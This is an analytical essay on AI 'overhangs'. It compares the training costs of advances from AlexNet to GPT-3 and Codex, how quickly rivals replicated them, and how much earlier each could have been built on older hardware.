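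OpenAI had been spending on games too. According to Epoch AI's list of large models, OpenAI Five, which played the video game Dota 2, cost $4 million in December 2019, and GPT-3 cost $2 million five months later. GPT-3 used about nine times as many operations per dollar. The list's figure for AlphaGo Zero, 6.5 × 10^20 FLOP, apparently leaves out the games it played against itself, so the implied gap, with GPT-3 using almost 500 times as much compute, is probably too large.

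Those games took up nearly all of its compute and taught it nothing except Go. But people had already written GPT-3's examples, so OpenAI could use almost all of its compute to train the model on them. The accumulated web text let the same amount of compute achieve much more.

Whether GPT-3 passes the budget test therefore depends on whose budgets count as normal. Epoch AI finds that it cost about 130 times as much as a typical notable AI system of its time, and more than a hundred times as much as GPT-2. That was a leap in spending for language research, but for the richest laboratories it was a project of ordinary size on an unusual subject. This fits Gwern's view that GPT-3 used only a modest industrial research budget. Laboratories already had the money in 2017, but they preferred to spend it on game-playing systems. Sevilla and colleagues suggest that publicity may have justified the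 cost of those systems, whereas OpenAI could sell access to GPT-3.

### The six cases

The table below applies the test to the compute in each case. The costs are rough, and most include only chip use in the final run.

| Case | Chip cost of the run | An ordinary sum for the field? | Data | Main cause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet, 2012 | about $10 | yes, and by early 2011 | labels that Li's team had paid for | cheap chips |
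| Neural translation, 2014–2016 | under $100 in 2014; up to $300,000 for Google | yes for the contests, no for Google | free | cheap chips, then a bigger budget |
| AlphaGo, 2016 | a few thousand dollars, plus a large staff | no | free | bigger budget |
| GPT-3, 2020 | $700,000 to $2 million | no | free | bigger budget |
| Codex, 2021 | about $25,000 | yes | free | free code and an existing model |
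| DALL-E and GLIDE, 2021 | about $100,000 each | several times the norm | free | bigger budget, then a better method |

The cost given for early translation is the trend price of 8 × 10^18 FLOP, OpenAI's compute estimate for one of Sutskever and colleagues' networks. The true cost may have been two or three times higher because Nvidia charged a premium for data-centre chips, but a university could still have afforded it.

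The $300,000 estimate of Google's cost depends on a guess. OpenAI calculated the compute for a run on public data and multiplied it by 32 to allow for Google's much larger private collection. Without that multiplier, the cost falls to about $10,000. Epoch AI puts the $300,000 figure at more than a thousand times the typical cost at the time, and even $10,000 was about forty times as high. Edinburgh won contests that year on a university's budget, so Google's money bought a service good enough for the public.

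DeepMind probably spent far more on AlphaGo's staff than on the chips used to train it. If its GPUs resembled the Nvidia K40, the 1,450 GPU-days of training used up $1,000 to $4,000 worth of hardware. DeepMind also had 15 to 20 people on the project, and Brundage wanted to adjust for such differences in effort. At $330,000 a year each, the median that Cottier and colleagues use for researchers at leading companies in later years, the team would have cost $5 million to $7 million annually. Staff also made up 29 to 49 per cent of the development cost of the four large language models that Cottier and colleagues examined, so hardware prices alone understate how far a rich company can outspend a university.

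Codex looks cheap because OpenAI had already paid for the GPT-3 family. At GPT-3's price per operation, the extra training on code cost about $25,000, close to what a typical notable system cost in 2021. Since OpenAI's code-only models eventually did just as well, another group could have skipped the GPT-3 training and trained on code for longer.

Data was free in five of the six cases, so almost every case would pass if the test covered only data. The differences between them come from compute and staff. An ordinary budget was enough for AlexNet, the contest-winning translation systems and Codex. The other advances also drew on free data, but it wasn't of much use until somebody decided to spend unusual sums.

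### Willingness to pay as a stock

One could object that this distinction is artificial, because a company with billions in the bank and no interest in large neural networks also holds an unused resource, which a change of mind can release overnight. Jones used "overhang" in this sense in 2020. Something similar happened after ChatGPT. *Trends in AI* reports that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter grew roughly sixfold in 2023 and has grown 2.5-fold a year since.

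Bigger budgets can also produce a sudden advance, but the money must first be spent on chips, buildings and power lines, and a gigawatt-scale data centre takes about two years to build. Orders, construction sites and company accounts give outsiders some warning. An advance like AlexNet gives almost none, because people already have the graphics cards at home and a student can use them without permission. Advances that depend on large budgets also start at a few rich firms that outsiders can identify beforehand.

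There is also less room now for a sudden decision to spend much more. When Carey wrote, raising the budget of the largest experiment from $10 million to 1 per cent of American national income, or $200 billion, would have meant a 20,000-fold increase. Raising it from Grok 4's $500 million to the same level would be a 400-fold increase. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* reports that the largest cloud companies' capital spending was on course to exceed their incoming cash by the end of 2026.

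Chips that companies have already bought for another purpose fall between the two mechanisms. Amodei and Hernandez pointed out in 2018 that most neural-network computing was used to run finished models, so a company could train on many more chips by diverting them from that work. Epoch AI finds that a large part of the world's AI compute is still not used by the leading laboratories. A firm that diverted such chips to one training run would need no new factory or data centre, and outsiders would have little warning. As in an overhang, the hardware would already exist, but only its owners and those who could afford to rent it at that scale could use it.

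## How fast others caught up

Cost estimates for past training runs depend on guesses about chip prices and staff. The time rivals took to follow provides a separate check on those estimates. Many groups should be able to copy a published method within months unless the work is expensive or requires rare skill, in which case only a few should manage it early on.

Only replication, in which another group trains its own system to about the same standard, tests this directly. Developers can also spread a capability to people who could not have built it, either by releasing a model's weights (the trained values of its parameters) for anybody with suitable hardware to run, or by selling access through an online service. Rethink Priorities' *Understanding the diffusion of large language models*, a 2022 study by Ben Cottier, estimated that generating 150 million English words cost $240 on a private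 copy of BLOOM, a free model similar to GPT-3, and $4,000 through OpenAI's service. Training such a model cost millions of dollars. The private copy also required an able programmer for about three months, while the service required almost no skill.

The table gives the time from each announcement to a notable follower. The GPT-3 dates are Cottier's.

| Original | Follower | Months | Main barrier | What followers could use |
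|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet, October 2012 | most ImageNet contestants, November 2013 | 13 | experience with neural networks | the paper, the labelled images, some of Krizhevsky's code |
| AlphaGo, March 2016 | Tencent's Fine Art, March 2017 | 12 | computing power and staff | DeepMind's paper, online game records |
| Google's neural translation, September 2016 | Microsoft, November 2016 | 2 | making the networks fast enough for the public | two years of papers and contest data |
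| AlphaGo Zero, October 2017 | Facebook's ELF OpenGo, May 2018 | 7 | computing power | DeepMind's paper |
| GPT-2, February 2019 | OpenGPT-2, August 2019 | 6 | withheld weights and training text | the paper, smaller versions of the model |
| GPT-3, May 2020 | DeepMind's Gopher, December 2020 | 7 | belief in the method | the paper, the scaling curves |
| GPT-3, May 2020 | Meta's OPT-175B, May 2022 | 23 | computing power, then expertise | the same, plus free training software |
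| Codex, July 2021 | Salesforce's CodeGen, March 2022 | 8 | computing power | the paper, HumanEval, public code |
| DALL-E 2, April 2022 | Stable Diffusion, August 2022 | 4 | computing power | CLIP, LAION's data, latent diffusion |
| o1, September 2024 | DeepSeek-R1, January 2025 | 4 | secrecy | very little about the training method |

### From AlexNet to GPT-2

According to Entropic Thoughts' *What Does an AI Revolution Look Like?*, only one or two ImageNet entries used deep networks in 2012, and almost all did a year later. Russakovsky and colleagues describe the 2014 entries similarly but don't give exact shares. Because the contest was annual, it couldn't have shown a lag much shorter than 13 months.

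Matthew Zeiler and Rob Fergus of New York University also copied AlexNet directly and came within 0.1 percentage points of its error rate. They trained their network on one GTX 580 for 12 days. Krizhevsky had used two cards for five to six days, which is about the same total card time. This confirms that other groups could afford the hardware.

Microsoft switched to neural translation too soon after Google to have started from Google's paper. Baidu had launched a neural service in China in May 2015, more than a year before Google, and the translation company Systran presented its own system in October 2016. These firms were working in parallel, using methods that researchers had published since 2014. The short lag is therefore good evidence that the ingredients were widely available, though it is a poor measure of how quickly anyone could copy Google's particular system.

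Go took more resources to copy. Tencent, one of China's largest technology companies, began building Fine Art around the time of AlphaGo's match with Lee Sedol, and a year later the program won a major computer Go tournament in Japan. After DeepMind described AlphaGo Zero, Facebook trained ELF OpenGo on about 2,000 GPUs for two weeks. ELF OpenGo won all 14 of its games against four leading Korean professionals, and Facebook released its weights.

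The Belgian programmer Gian-Carlo Pascutto tried to reproduce AlphaGo Zero without corporate funding. He calculated that repeating its training on ordinary hardware would take about 1,700 years, so he asked volunteers to run games on their home computers. His project, Leela Zero, started within days of DeepMind's paper. Hundreds of people pooled the computing power of their gaming graphics cards, and in 2018 the program became one of the strongest Go programs in the world.

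In February 2019 David Wu described KataGo, which surpassed ELF OpenGo after 19 days on fewer than 30 GPUs. It used at most 570 GPU-days, compared with about 28,000 for ELF OpenGo. Better methods had reduced the compute needed to reach that level roughly fiftyfold in nine months. The small amount of compute used by a later system therefore does not prove that the original could have been built with as little.

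OpenAI initially withheld the full GPT-2 model for fear of misuse. Two Brown University students, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, trained a model of the same size with about $50,000 worth of cloud computing. They recreated the training text by collecting pages linked from Reddit, as OpenAI had done. OpenAI released its full version three months later.

### GPT-3 and the companies that could copy it

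GPT-3 fits the pattern of a bigger budget much better. Cottier was 85 per cent confident that, in the two years after GPT-3's publication, all publicly known models like it came from AI companies with more than $10 million in capital, sometimes in partnership with universities or governments. Meta's OPT-175B was the first successful explicit replication. EleutherAI, a volunteer group, had tried to replicate GPT-3 but failed.

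Compute was the main obstacle, followed by expertise. Datasets and ideas were not significant bottlenecks. Cottier estimated that a typical project of this kind spent about 16 times as much on compute as on salaries (90 per cent interval from 3 to 81), and about 31 times as much as on collecting the raw text.

Copying GPT-3 became cheaper with time. By the same study's estimates, Meta's final training run for OPT-175B cost about a seventh of what OpenAI's had for GPT-3, partly because Meta used Nvidia's newer A100 chips, which were up to six times as efficient as the V100s used to train GPT-3. Free software for training large models had also improved. OPT-175B was built by a core team of 11 people, compared with 25 for GPT-3.

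Money and skill were partly interchangeable. Cottier estimated that with $2 million for computing, only the best three to seven laboratories could have replicated GPT-3, because that budget left little room for failed runs. With $10 million, about four people with two years' combined experience of training large models would have been enough.

DeepMind had the money and skill, and within seven months it had trained Gopher, a better model than GPT-3. Cottier concluded that DeepMind and Google had lacked only the insight that models like GPT-3 were so useful and improved so predictably with size. This supports Gwern's explanation that richer companies did not act sooner because they did not believe in the method. *Scaling Hypothesis Revisited* recalls that many readers first dismissed GPT-3 as a colossal waste of computing for moderate gains, and that opinion changed over the next six months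 as people saw what it wrote through OpenAI's service. In Cottier's ranking, publicity about GPT-3's abilities did more to speed up copying than donated computing time or free software.

DeepMind published Gopher in December 2021, a year after training it, so to outsiders it appeared to trail GPT-3 by 19 months instead of seven. Cottier estimated that DeepMind could have published nine months sooner, and that OpenAI had held back the GPT-3 paper for four months. Both developers seem to have wanted to delay wide access to a powerful model.

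A long lag can also mean that few people tried. Cottier knew of only two explicit attempts to replicate GPT-3, because most groups preferred to build something slightly different. The 23 months are therefore an upper limit on how long a determined company would have needed. A lack of interest is less likely to explain why no university or small company built an equivalent alone, since interest in GPT-3 was widespread by 2021.

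### Codex, Stable Diffusion and DeepSeek-R1

Later followers were quicker than Meta had been with GPT-3. Salesforce took eight months to match Codex with CodeGen, whose largest model, with 16 billion parameters, solved 29.3 per cent of HumanEval's problems on the first attempt, compared with 28.8 per cent for Codex. Unlike OpenAI, Salesforce also released the weights. Anyone could download the code from GitHub, and the computing was expensive but a software company could easily afford it, so eight months is about what one would expect from an overhang of public code.

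Rombach and colleagues published Stable Diffusion's design four months before DALL-E 2 appeared, so Stable Diffusion was hardly a copy. A start-up called Stability AI paid for much of the computing. As with translation, the short interval between the two releases reflects parallel work on common materials. Stable Diffusion's weights were free and the model ran on a good gaming card, so it also reached people who were still waiting for access to OpenAI's service.

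DeepSeek had the least to work from, because OpenAI hid o1's full reasoning from users and did not publish its training method. R1 still came close to o1's scores four months later. One article listed in Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* describes R1 as rivalling o1 at a thirtieth of the cost. A lab that quickly copies a secret method must already have had nearly everything it needed, so fast copying of this kind is especially strong evidence of common resources.

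Distillation, which means training a model on another model's answers, may have helped DeepSeek catch up. OpenAI accused DeepSeek of this soon after R1's release. A follower that distils gets some of the benefit of the leader's spending without matching it, so its speed is weaker evidence that the resources were cheap. Models with equal scores may also differ in usefulness. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) wrote in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* that nobody used R1 for economically valuable work, although they thought the open models of 2026 could do many of the same programming tasks as closed ones.

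### Open and closed models in 2025 and 2026

Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model, while a closed model is available only through its developer's products. The most closely watched measure of catching up is now how long open models take to match closed ones. Epoch AI has published several estimates. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) used an index from the testing company Artificial Analysis, and *How far behind are open models?* compared results on 17 benchmarks. Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026) reports an estimate from the UK's AI Safety Institute.

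| Estimate | What it measures | Lag of the best open models, months |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, October 2025 | Epoch Capabilities Index | 3 |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | Epoch Capabilities Index | 4 |
| yaroslavvb, June 2026 | Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index | 3.4 |
| UK institute, August 2026 | skill at attacking and defending computers | 4 to 7 |
| Epoch AI, September 2026 | understanding photos of furniture assembly | about 7 |
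| Epoch AI, October 2026 | skill at attacking and defending computers | 6 to 7 |
| *How far behind are open models?* | nine public benchmarks | 4 to 6 |
| *How far behind are open models?* | eight private benchmarks | 8 to 10 |

The lag is longer on private benchmarks, whose questions developers have not seen. Some open models have probably learned to do well specifically on public tests, so the three- and four-month estimates may be too short. The gap on these 17 benchmarks was smallest around the release of R1.

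A lag measured in months can also understate how far ahead the leaders are. Epoch AI's four-month lag corresponds to an average gap of 8 points, which closed models would take almost seven months to gain at their rate of 14 points a year. This may be partly because the leaders advance in steps. For example, yaroslavvb measures each open model's lag from the first closed model to score at least as high, and that model may have scored much higher. In April 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K2.6, which scored 151.6 on Epoch AI's index. Google's Gemini 3 Pro had scored 153.5 five months earlier, and GPT-5.5 Pro, released three days after Kimi K2.6, scored 159.4.

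Large budgets may determine which company reaches a level of capability first, but they do not seem to protect its lead for long. Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 scored 148.2 in January 2026, less than two points below GPT-5, which OpenAI had released in August 2025. Epoch AI estimates that Moonshot used about an eleventh of GPT-5's training compute, although the figure for GPT-5 is speculative. Cheaper methods and distillation may let other companies catch up within half a year.

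Ordinary hardware becomes sufficient to run a given capability almost as quickly. In August 2025, Epoch AI found that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics card matched the best models from a year or less earlier. The finding applies to running these models and does not show that they could have been trained on such a card.

### Discoveries made at the same time

When two groups make the same discovery independently, it can be a stronger sign of a shared resource than when one group quickly copies another, because neither had the other's success as a guide. In September 2014, Bahdanau and colleagues and Sutskever and colleagues posted their neural translation systems within days of each other. Both groups had public parallel texts and a few GPUs, and both had read the same earlier papers, which are also a shared resource.

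No other developer seems to have built an equivalent of GPT-3 at about the same time. Cottier guessed that if OpenAI had not published GPT-3 and its scaling laws, another developer would have taken six more months to discover either, with a 90 per cent interval of 1 to 18 months.

By 2026 others sometimes caught up much faster. The Exponential Time Hypothesis, proposed in 1999, stated that every method for solving 3-SAT with n variables needs at least about 2^(cn) steps, for some fixed c above zero. 3-SAT is the problem of deciding whether some choice of true and false values satisfies a list of simple conditions. On 26 October 2026 OpenAI announced that its model had found a faster method, in which the exponent grows more slowly than n. Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) reports that Anthropic then released its own paper, *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT*,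 and that researchers Ryan O'Donnell and Shiva Kintali had posted simpler proofs by 28 October.

Unlike O'Donnell and Kintali, Anthropic's model apparently did not work from a published answer. Anthropic dates its model's discovery of the core algorithm to 16 October, ten days before OpenAI's announcement. The date is self-reported, but nothing known about the case contradicts it. *AI Models Independently Refute 27-Year-Old ETH Conjecture* (Voss, 2026) treats the two results as independent.

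A month later both companies proved VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic counterpart of P ≠ NP. The result means that efficient arithmetic circuits cannot compute certain polynomials. The companies posted their proofs about four hours apart. According to the Chinese news report *两大AI公司同日公布“VP≠VNP”问题证明* (Zhang, 2026), the proofs used some similar ideas but differed at key steps. One would expect this from two models that had learned from the same literature and then worked separately.

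The most obvious shared resource is that literature. Mathematicians had published it for one another over decades, and it was available to anyone training a model. In this respect the results resemble the release of a data overhang. But they also required a model able to use the literature, and only a few very rich companies had one. Anthropic and OpenAI also had similar chips and similar ways of training on problems that a computer can check, so their models may have reached the required ability at about the same time.

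After OpenAI disproved a conjecture about distances between points that Paul Erdős posed in 1946, Anthropic gave the problem to its model Claude Mythos. The Decoder's *Claude Mythos reportedly solves OpenAI's landmark Erdős problem* describes how separate copies of the model developed approaches, one copy summarised them, and further copies continued from the summaries. Mythos found a proof, often by a different route from OpenAI's. Anthropic already knew that the problem was within a model's reach, so this was a fast replication and not an independent discovery. Sholto Douglas, an Anthropic engineer, has used the word "overhang" for the mathematics that such models could already do. He was describing the unused ability of a finished model, as in the supposed coding overhang of 2025.

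Rumours can give the same kind of help. In September 2026 OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, the question of whether the equations of fluid flow can break down. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster had been working on the problem with Levent Alpöge of Anthropic, and he alleges, according to Scientific American, that rumours of their method had reached OpenAI. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, admitted starting the project after hearing that Anthropic's models had solved a major problem, but said the approaches appeared to be different. Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) reports that OpenAI denies having looked at the pair's data. The company thought it unlikely, but could not rule out, that anonymised data from their use of its products had helped improve its models. Even if the method did not leak, the rumour gave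 OpenAI reason to think that a large effort might pay off.

Some coincidences are also likely because companies choose the same targets. Famous open problems make good tests of a model, and Scientific American's *ChatGPT just proved another 50-year-old math conjecture* describes heavy investment in pure mathematics for that purpose. In early October OpenAI released solutions to 372 major problems. *Open No More* (Fortnow, 2026) reports that this was under 10 per cent of the problems OpenAI's model had attempted. If a rival's model solved a random tenth of the same list, it would solve about 37 of the same 372 by chance, and more if the two models found the same problems easy. Shared targets explain why both companies solved the same problem, but not why both became able to solve it in the same few weeks.

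Publication dates also exaggerate the coincidence. A company with an unpublished proof has a strong reason to post it as soon as a rival announces one, which may be why Anthropic held its refutation for ten days and then published it on the same day as OpenAI's. In December 2026 the two companies jointly announced that each had separately found weaknesses in some of the mathematics behind encryption. The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always* (2026) reports that they consulted the American government on the timing and will not publish exact dates of discovery, so outsiders cannot tell whether the discoveries were days or months apart.

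## How much earlier each advance could have come

How quickly others copied an advance shows how easy it was to follow, but not how long it had been possible before anyone made it. Estimating that delay requires a budget and three dates: when people knew the method, when the data existed, and when the compute first cost no more than the budget.

earliest feasible date = the latest of the three dates

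slack = date of the advance − earliest feasible date

A long slack supports the overhang interpretation, because people had everything they needed but did not use it, while a short one suggests that the advance came almost as soon as it could have.

The slack can be short even when there was an overhang, if the method came last. In the birdsong example, the clubs had enough recordings by year 5, $4,000 bought enough compute in year 6, and the student found the method in year 10. The earliest feasible date is year 10 and the slack is zero, even though the data and affordable compute had both been available for four years. It therefore helps to also calculate the resource wait, which leaves out the method and counts from the date when both resources were available.

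### AlexNet on older graphics cards

Suppose the budget for AlexNet is $2,000 worth of graphics cards, about twice what Krizhevsky's two GTX 580s cost. Training took five to six days. If training time depends only on a card's peak speed, then

days on two older cards = 5.5 × speed of a GTX 580 ÷ speed of the older card

TechPowerUp's *GeForce 8800 GTX* gives the speed of a high-end card that gamers could buy in 2007, and TechSpot's *Nvidia GeForce GTX 285* does the same for one from 2009. Erdil and Besiroglu (2024) give the GTX 580's speed in *Introducing the distributed training interactive simulator*.

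| Card | Launch | Price | Peak speed, billion FLOP per second | Memory | Days to train AlexNet on two cards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8800 GTX | November 2006 | $599 | 346 | 0.77 GB | 25 |
| GTX 285 | January 2009 | $359 | 708 | 1 GB | 12 |
| GTX 580 | November 2010 | about $500 | 1,581 | 3 GB | 5 to 6 (actual) |

Peak speed probably overstates how well the older cards would have performed. The Swiss group's program ran two to three times as fast on a GTX 480 as on a GTX 285. TechPowerUp's *NVIDIA GeForce GTX 280* summarises game tests in which the GTX 580 was about 24 per cent faster than the GTX 480. Multiplying these two ratios gives an estimate of 14 to 20 days for a pair of GTX 285s, rather than the 12 that peak speed implies.

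Memory was a tighter limit than speed. Krizhevsky's cards had 3 gigabytes each, twice as much as the standard version described in TechPowerUp's *NVIDIA GeForce GTX 580*, and he still split the network between them. Each card held about 30 million parameters. Training stores three four-byte numbers for each parameter (its value, the latest correction and a running average of past corrections), which takes 360 megabytes. That would have left an 8800 GTX with about 400 megabytes for the outputs of all the layers. Processing fewer images at a time shrinks those outputs, so the network would probably have fitted, but with some loss of speed.

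A single training run was therefore possible in 2007, the year Nvidia released CUDA. But Krizhevsky needed about a year of experiments to develop the winning network, and on two 8800 GTXs those experiments would have taken four and a half years. In 2009, five GTX 285s would have matched the total speed of the two GTX 580s he used, for about $1,800, as long as he could keep all five fully in use. So 2009 is a reasonable estimate of when enough compute was available for the whole project.

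ImageNet opened in 2009, and the contest's 1.2 million training images followed in 2010. Rectified linear units also date from 2010. Dropout came last, when Hinton's group described it in July 2012, three months before the contest results.

AlexNet's slack is therefore about three months, and its resource wait is two to three years. If a network without dropout could have won, the slack would also be about two years.

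### GPT-3 at two budgets

GPT-3's compute date depends much more on the budget. *Empirical Evidence Against "The Longest Training Run"* uses an Epoch AI estimate in which the compute a dollar buys grows at a continuous rate of g = 0.281 a year, which means that it doubles about every two and a half years. The date at which GPT-3's training run first fitted a given budget is then

compute date = May 2020 + ln(cost in 2020 ÷ budget) ÷ g

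One natural budget is $1.5 million, the cost of AlphaGo Zero in 2017 on Epoch AI's price trend. GPT-3 cost $700,000 on the same trend. The natural logarithm of 0.7 ÷ 1.5 is −0.76, and dividing it by the trend's annual rate of 0.281 gives −2.7, so the compute date is 2.7 years before GPT-3, in about September 2017.

The other budget is the $43,000 that GPT-2 cost. GPT-3 cost 107 times as much at rental prices, so the same formula gives a date 16.6 years after GPT-3.

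| | $1.5 million | $43,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Method (the transformer) | June 2017 | June 2017 |
| Data (enough archived web pages) | 2017 or earlier | 2017 or earlier |
| Compute | September 2017 | about the end of 2036 |
| Earliest feasible date | September 2017 | about the end of 2036 |
| Slack | 2.7 years | −16.6 years |

A negative slack means that somebody paid to have the advance early. A laboratory with DeepMind's budget could have trained GPT-3 nearly three years earlier. A group with GPT-2's budget of $43,000 would have had to wait more than sixteen years after GPT-3 appeared if it relied only on falling chip prices. Better methods shorten that wait a great deal. Willison (2026) reproduces Andrej Karpathy's estimate that the cost of training GPT-2 has fallen about 2.5-fold a year. If GPT-3's cost fell as fast, $43,000 would have been enough by the middle of 2025.

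With a larger budget, enough compute was available even earlier. Erdil and Besiroglu simulated the largest training run possible on GTX 580s and found that 16 million of them could do 10^26 FLOP in three months, for about $5 billion. GPT-3 needed about a 320th of that, or some 50,000 cards costing $15 million. A large company could have afforded them in 2012, but the transformer wasn't introduced until 2017. The simulation assumes ideal conditions, and some of the cards' communication delays are guesses.

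Government machines were powerful enough to train smaller models even earlier. The blogger dynomight calculates that BlueGene/L, a $290 million supercomputer for nuclear weapons research, running at full speed, could have trained GPT-2 in 41 days in late 2005. GPT-3 would have taken about 36 years. The training text would have been harder to get in 2005, as one of dynomight's readers pointed out, because OpenAI chose GPT-2's pages from links on Reddit, which opened only that year.

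### The other four cases

The remaining estimates are rougher. If the estimated cost of compute is off by a factor of two, the compute date moves by two and a half years.

| Advance | Data and affordable compute | Method | Slack | Resource wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neural translation wins contests, 2016 | about 2011 | 2014 to 2015 | under 2 years | about 5 years |
| AlphaGo beats Lee Sedol, March 2016 | about 2011 | late 2014 to 2015 | 0 to 15 months | about 5 years |
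| Codex, July 2021 | 2017 to 2019 | 2017 to 2020 | 1 to 4 years | 2 to 4 years |
| GLIDE, December 2021 | 2018 or earlier | June 2020 to May 2021 | 7 to 18 months | 3 years or more |

Eight GTX 580s running at a third of their peak speed would have trained one of Sutskever and colleagues' translation networks in about 22 days. The eight cards together cost $4,000 in late 2010, and the parliamentary texts already existed. The field still lacked attention and back-translation.

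The chips used to train AlphaGo lost $1,000 to $4,000 in value during training. Five years earlier, the same compute would have cost about four times as much, still far less than the team's salaries. The lower estimate of how much earlier AlphaGo could have come is based on treating the value network as a necessary part of the method, since DeepMind developed it for AlphaGo.

Codex has the largest upper estimate of how much earlier it could have come. Its extra training cost about $25,000 in 2021 and would have cost roughly three times as much in 2017, when the transformer appeared and GitHub was nine years old. The lower estimate applies if nobody would have tried it before seeing GPT-3 write simple functions. GLIDE's range depends on whether the method dates from the first high-quality diffusion images or from the paper in which diffusion overtook GANs.

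### Rerunning 1989

Some people have tested such dates by experiment. In 2022 Karpathy rebuilt a network that Yann LeCun and colleagues had trained in 1989 to read handwritten digits from postcodes. The network had 9,760 parameters and learned from 7,291 small images. The original images no longer exist, so Karpathy made similar ones from MNIST. The 1989 network took three days to train on a workstation and misread 102 of 2,007 test digits, while his copy took 90 seconds on a laptop and misread 82.

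He then added later methods while keeping the network about the same size.

| Change, added to those before it | Test digits misread |
|---|---|
| Copy of the 1989 network | 82 |
| Modern penalty for wrong answers | 87 |
| Modern procedure for adjusting parameters | 72 |
| Shifting the images slightly, with longer training | 43 |
| Dropout and rectified linear units, with longer training | 32 |

When Karpathy applied later methods to the 1989 digit reader, they removed about 60 per cent of its errors. Training took nearly four times as long, or about 12 days on a 1989 workstation. Using seven times as many images reduced the errors to only 54 with the old methods, but to 24 with the new ones. The 1989 workstation could therefore have supported a much better digit reader, though nothing like AlexNet. Karpathy found that further gains would probably need a larger network, and therefore a faster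 computer.

The last row also gives a rough idea of how much worse AlexNet might have done without dropout. If its errors had risen in the same proportion as in that row, where they went from 32 to 43, its error rate on the 2010 ImageNet pictures would have been about 23 per cent instead of 17.0, still below the previous best of 25.7. But AlexNet had thousands of times as many parameters and could overfit much more badly, so its error rate might have risen more.

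### Modern chess programs on old computers

In 2020 Michael Hippke ran a similar test with chess. He took Stockfish 8, a program from 2016, and repeatedly cut the number of positions it could examine. He played faster and slower versions against each other to measure how many rating points the program lost with each cut. The oldest processor he found that could examine enough positions to play at Kasparov's level was a 100-megahertz Intel 486 from 1994. Deep Blue reached that level three years later, using a supercomputer with 480 special chess chips.

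Hippke revised the date in 2021. His first estimate relied on general measures of processor speed, whereas *A closer look at chess scalings (into the past)* uses Stockfish's measured speed on old machines. The new date is 1997, compared with about 2006 for the PC programs of the time, a gap of around ten years. The true date could be earlier, because a Pentium 75 from 1995 examined 6,200 positions a second, or about 140,000 in the 22.5 seconds Hippke allowed per move. Stockfish's rating when examining that many positions was nearly 3,000, above Kasparov's 2,860. Hippke warns that dates before 2000 rely on speeds that could be wrong by a factor of a few.

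Better methods help less on very slow machines. Halving the number of positions Stockfish searched lowered its rating by 14 points at the top of the range and by 335 at the bottom.

Christiano asked for the reverse test, an old program on new hardware. Hippke tried Rebel 6, a program from the 1990s, but it lost all 1,000 games to a modern Stockfish, so the gap couldn't be measured. For a closer match, *Benchmarking an old chess engine on new hardware* compares two versions of Stockfish and reports that the 2013 version needed about 32 times as much compute to match the 2021 version. Good desktop processors became eight times as fast in those eight years. At that pace, the old program would have needed more than thirteen years of hardware progress to make up for eight years of software improvements.

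### Language models on old hardware

Nobody appears to have trained a useful language model on a machine from before 2010, but people have run smaller tests. Hackaday's *Training A Transformer With 1970s-era Technology* (2026) describes a programmer who trained a transformer on a PDP-11, a 1970s minicomputer. According to BestHub's *Training a Transformer on a 1970s PDP‑11 Takes Only 5.5 Minutes*, the model had 1,216 parameters and learned a simple task about positions in a sequence perfectly after about 350 training steps. This shows that a transformer can be trained on such a machine, but a network that small cannot learn a language.

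Another enthusiast ran a small version of Meta's Llama 2 design on a 2005 laptop with one gigabyte of memory and used it to write children's stories, as Slashdot's *Software Engineer Runs Generative AI On 20-Year-Old PowerBook G4* reports. The laptop only ran the finished model, though, and training a model takes much more compute than running it.

Calculation suggests that the hardware of 2012 could have trained much more advanced models. Willison (2024) describes a program by Karpathy that trains the smallest GPT-2, with 124 million parameters, on 10 billion tokens, which takes about 7.4 × 10^18 FLOP. AlexNet's two graphics cards, running at a third of their peak speed, could have done this in about twelve weeks.

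Later methods can also reduce the compute needed on hardware from the time of the original advance. In *Cramming*, Jonas Geiping and Tom Goldstein limited themselves to one day on a single consumer graphics card to train a model like BERT, an influential language model that Google released in 2018. *24 Hours on an Old Consumer GPU* notes that the card dates from the same period as BERT. Geiping and Goldstein came close to BERT's performance with far less compute than Google had used.

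Gundlach and colleagues cite a finding that the compute needed to match AlexNet's accuracy in image recognition fell 44-fold between 2012 and 2019. If that saving carried over fully to older chips, the methods of 2019 could have reached the same accuracy in about 14 hours on two 8800 GTX graphics cards. An ordinary CPU of AlexNet's time could have done it in two to seventeen days, so graphics cards would hardly have been necessary.

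### Objections to these dates

All these reruns start with a recipe that people at the time did not have. dynomight contrasts GPT-2 with the Moon landing. In 1961 American engineers knew the physics and what they had to build, so a large investment made sense. In 2000 nobody knew how to make language models much better, what that would cost or how good the results might be. Cheaper compute allowed more experiments, and good results attracted people and money, which led to more ideas. On this account, a laboratory in 2005 had no reason to spend weeks training a language model on a $290 million machine.

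dynomight also imagines a later civilisation that has 2005's computers and knows only that 10^21 FLOP and a great deal of text will produce a useful model. It would probably build one sooner than people did, though dynomight calls this debatable. If so, part of what was missing in 2005 was confidence and not technique. That fits an overhang well, since an unused stock is exactly what one would expect when nobody knows that it is worth using. It does not show that anyone could reasonably have acted earlier.

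Another problem is that people tend to date a method by its most famous part, even when it also depended on smaller tricks. Besides the transformer, GPT-2 relied on better ways to adjust parameters, to keep the numbers in each layer within a sensible range and to divide text into tokens. In Karpathy's test, more than half of the improvement came from shifting the images slightly and training for longer, a simple trick that he did not find in the 1989 paper. Adding the modern penalty alone raised the number of errors from 82 to 87, so a researcher in 1989 who tried only that change might well have dropped it.

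Failed attempts are also easy to miss, because people seldom publish them. If several groups trained large networks on ImageNet in 2010 and got poor results, the method was less ready than its publication dates suggest, and AlexNet could not have come as much earlier. The wait for resources would stay the same, since those failures don't change when the graphics cards and labeled images became available.

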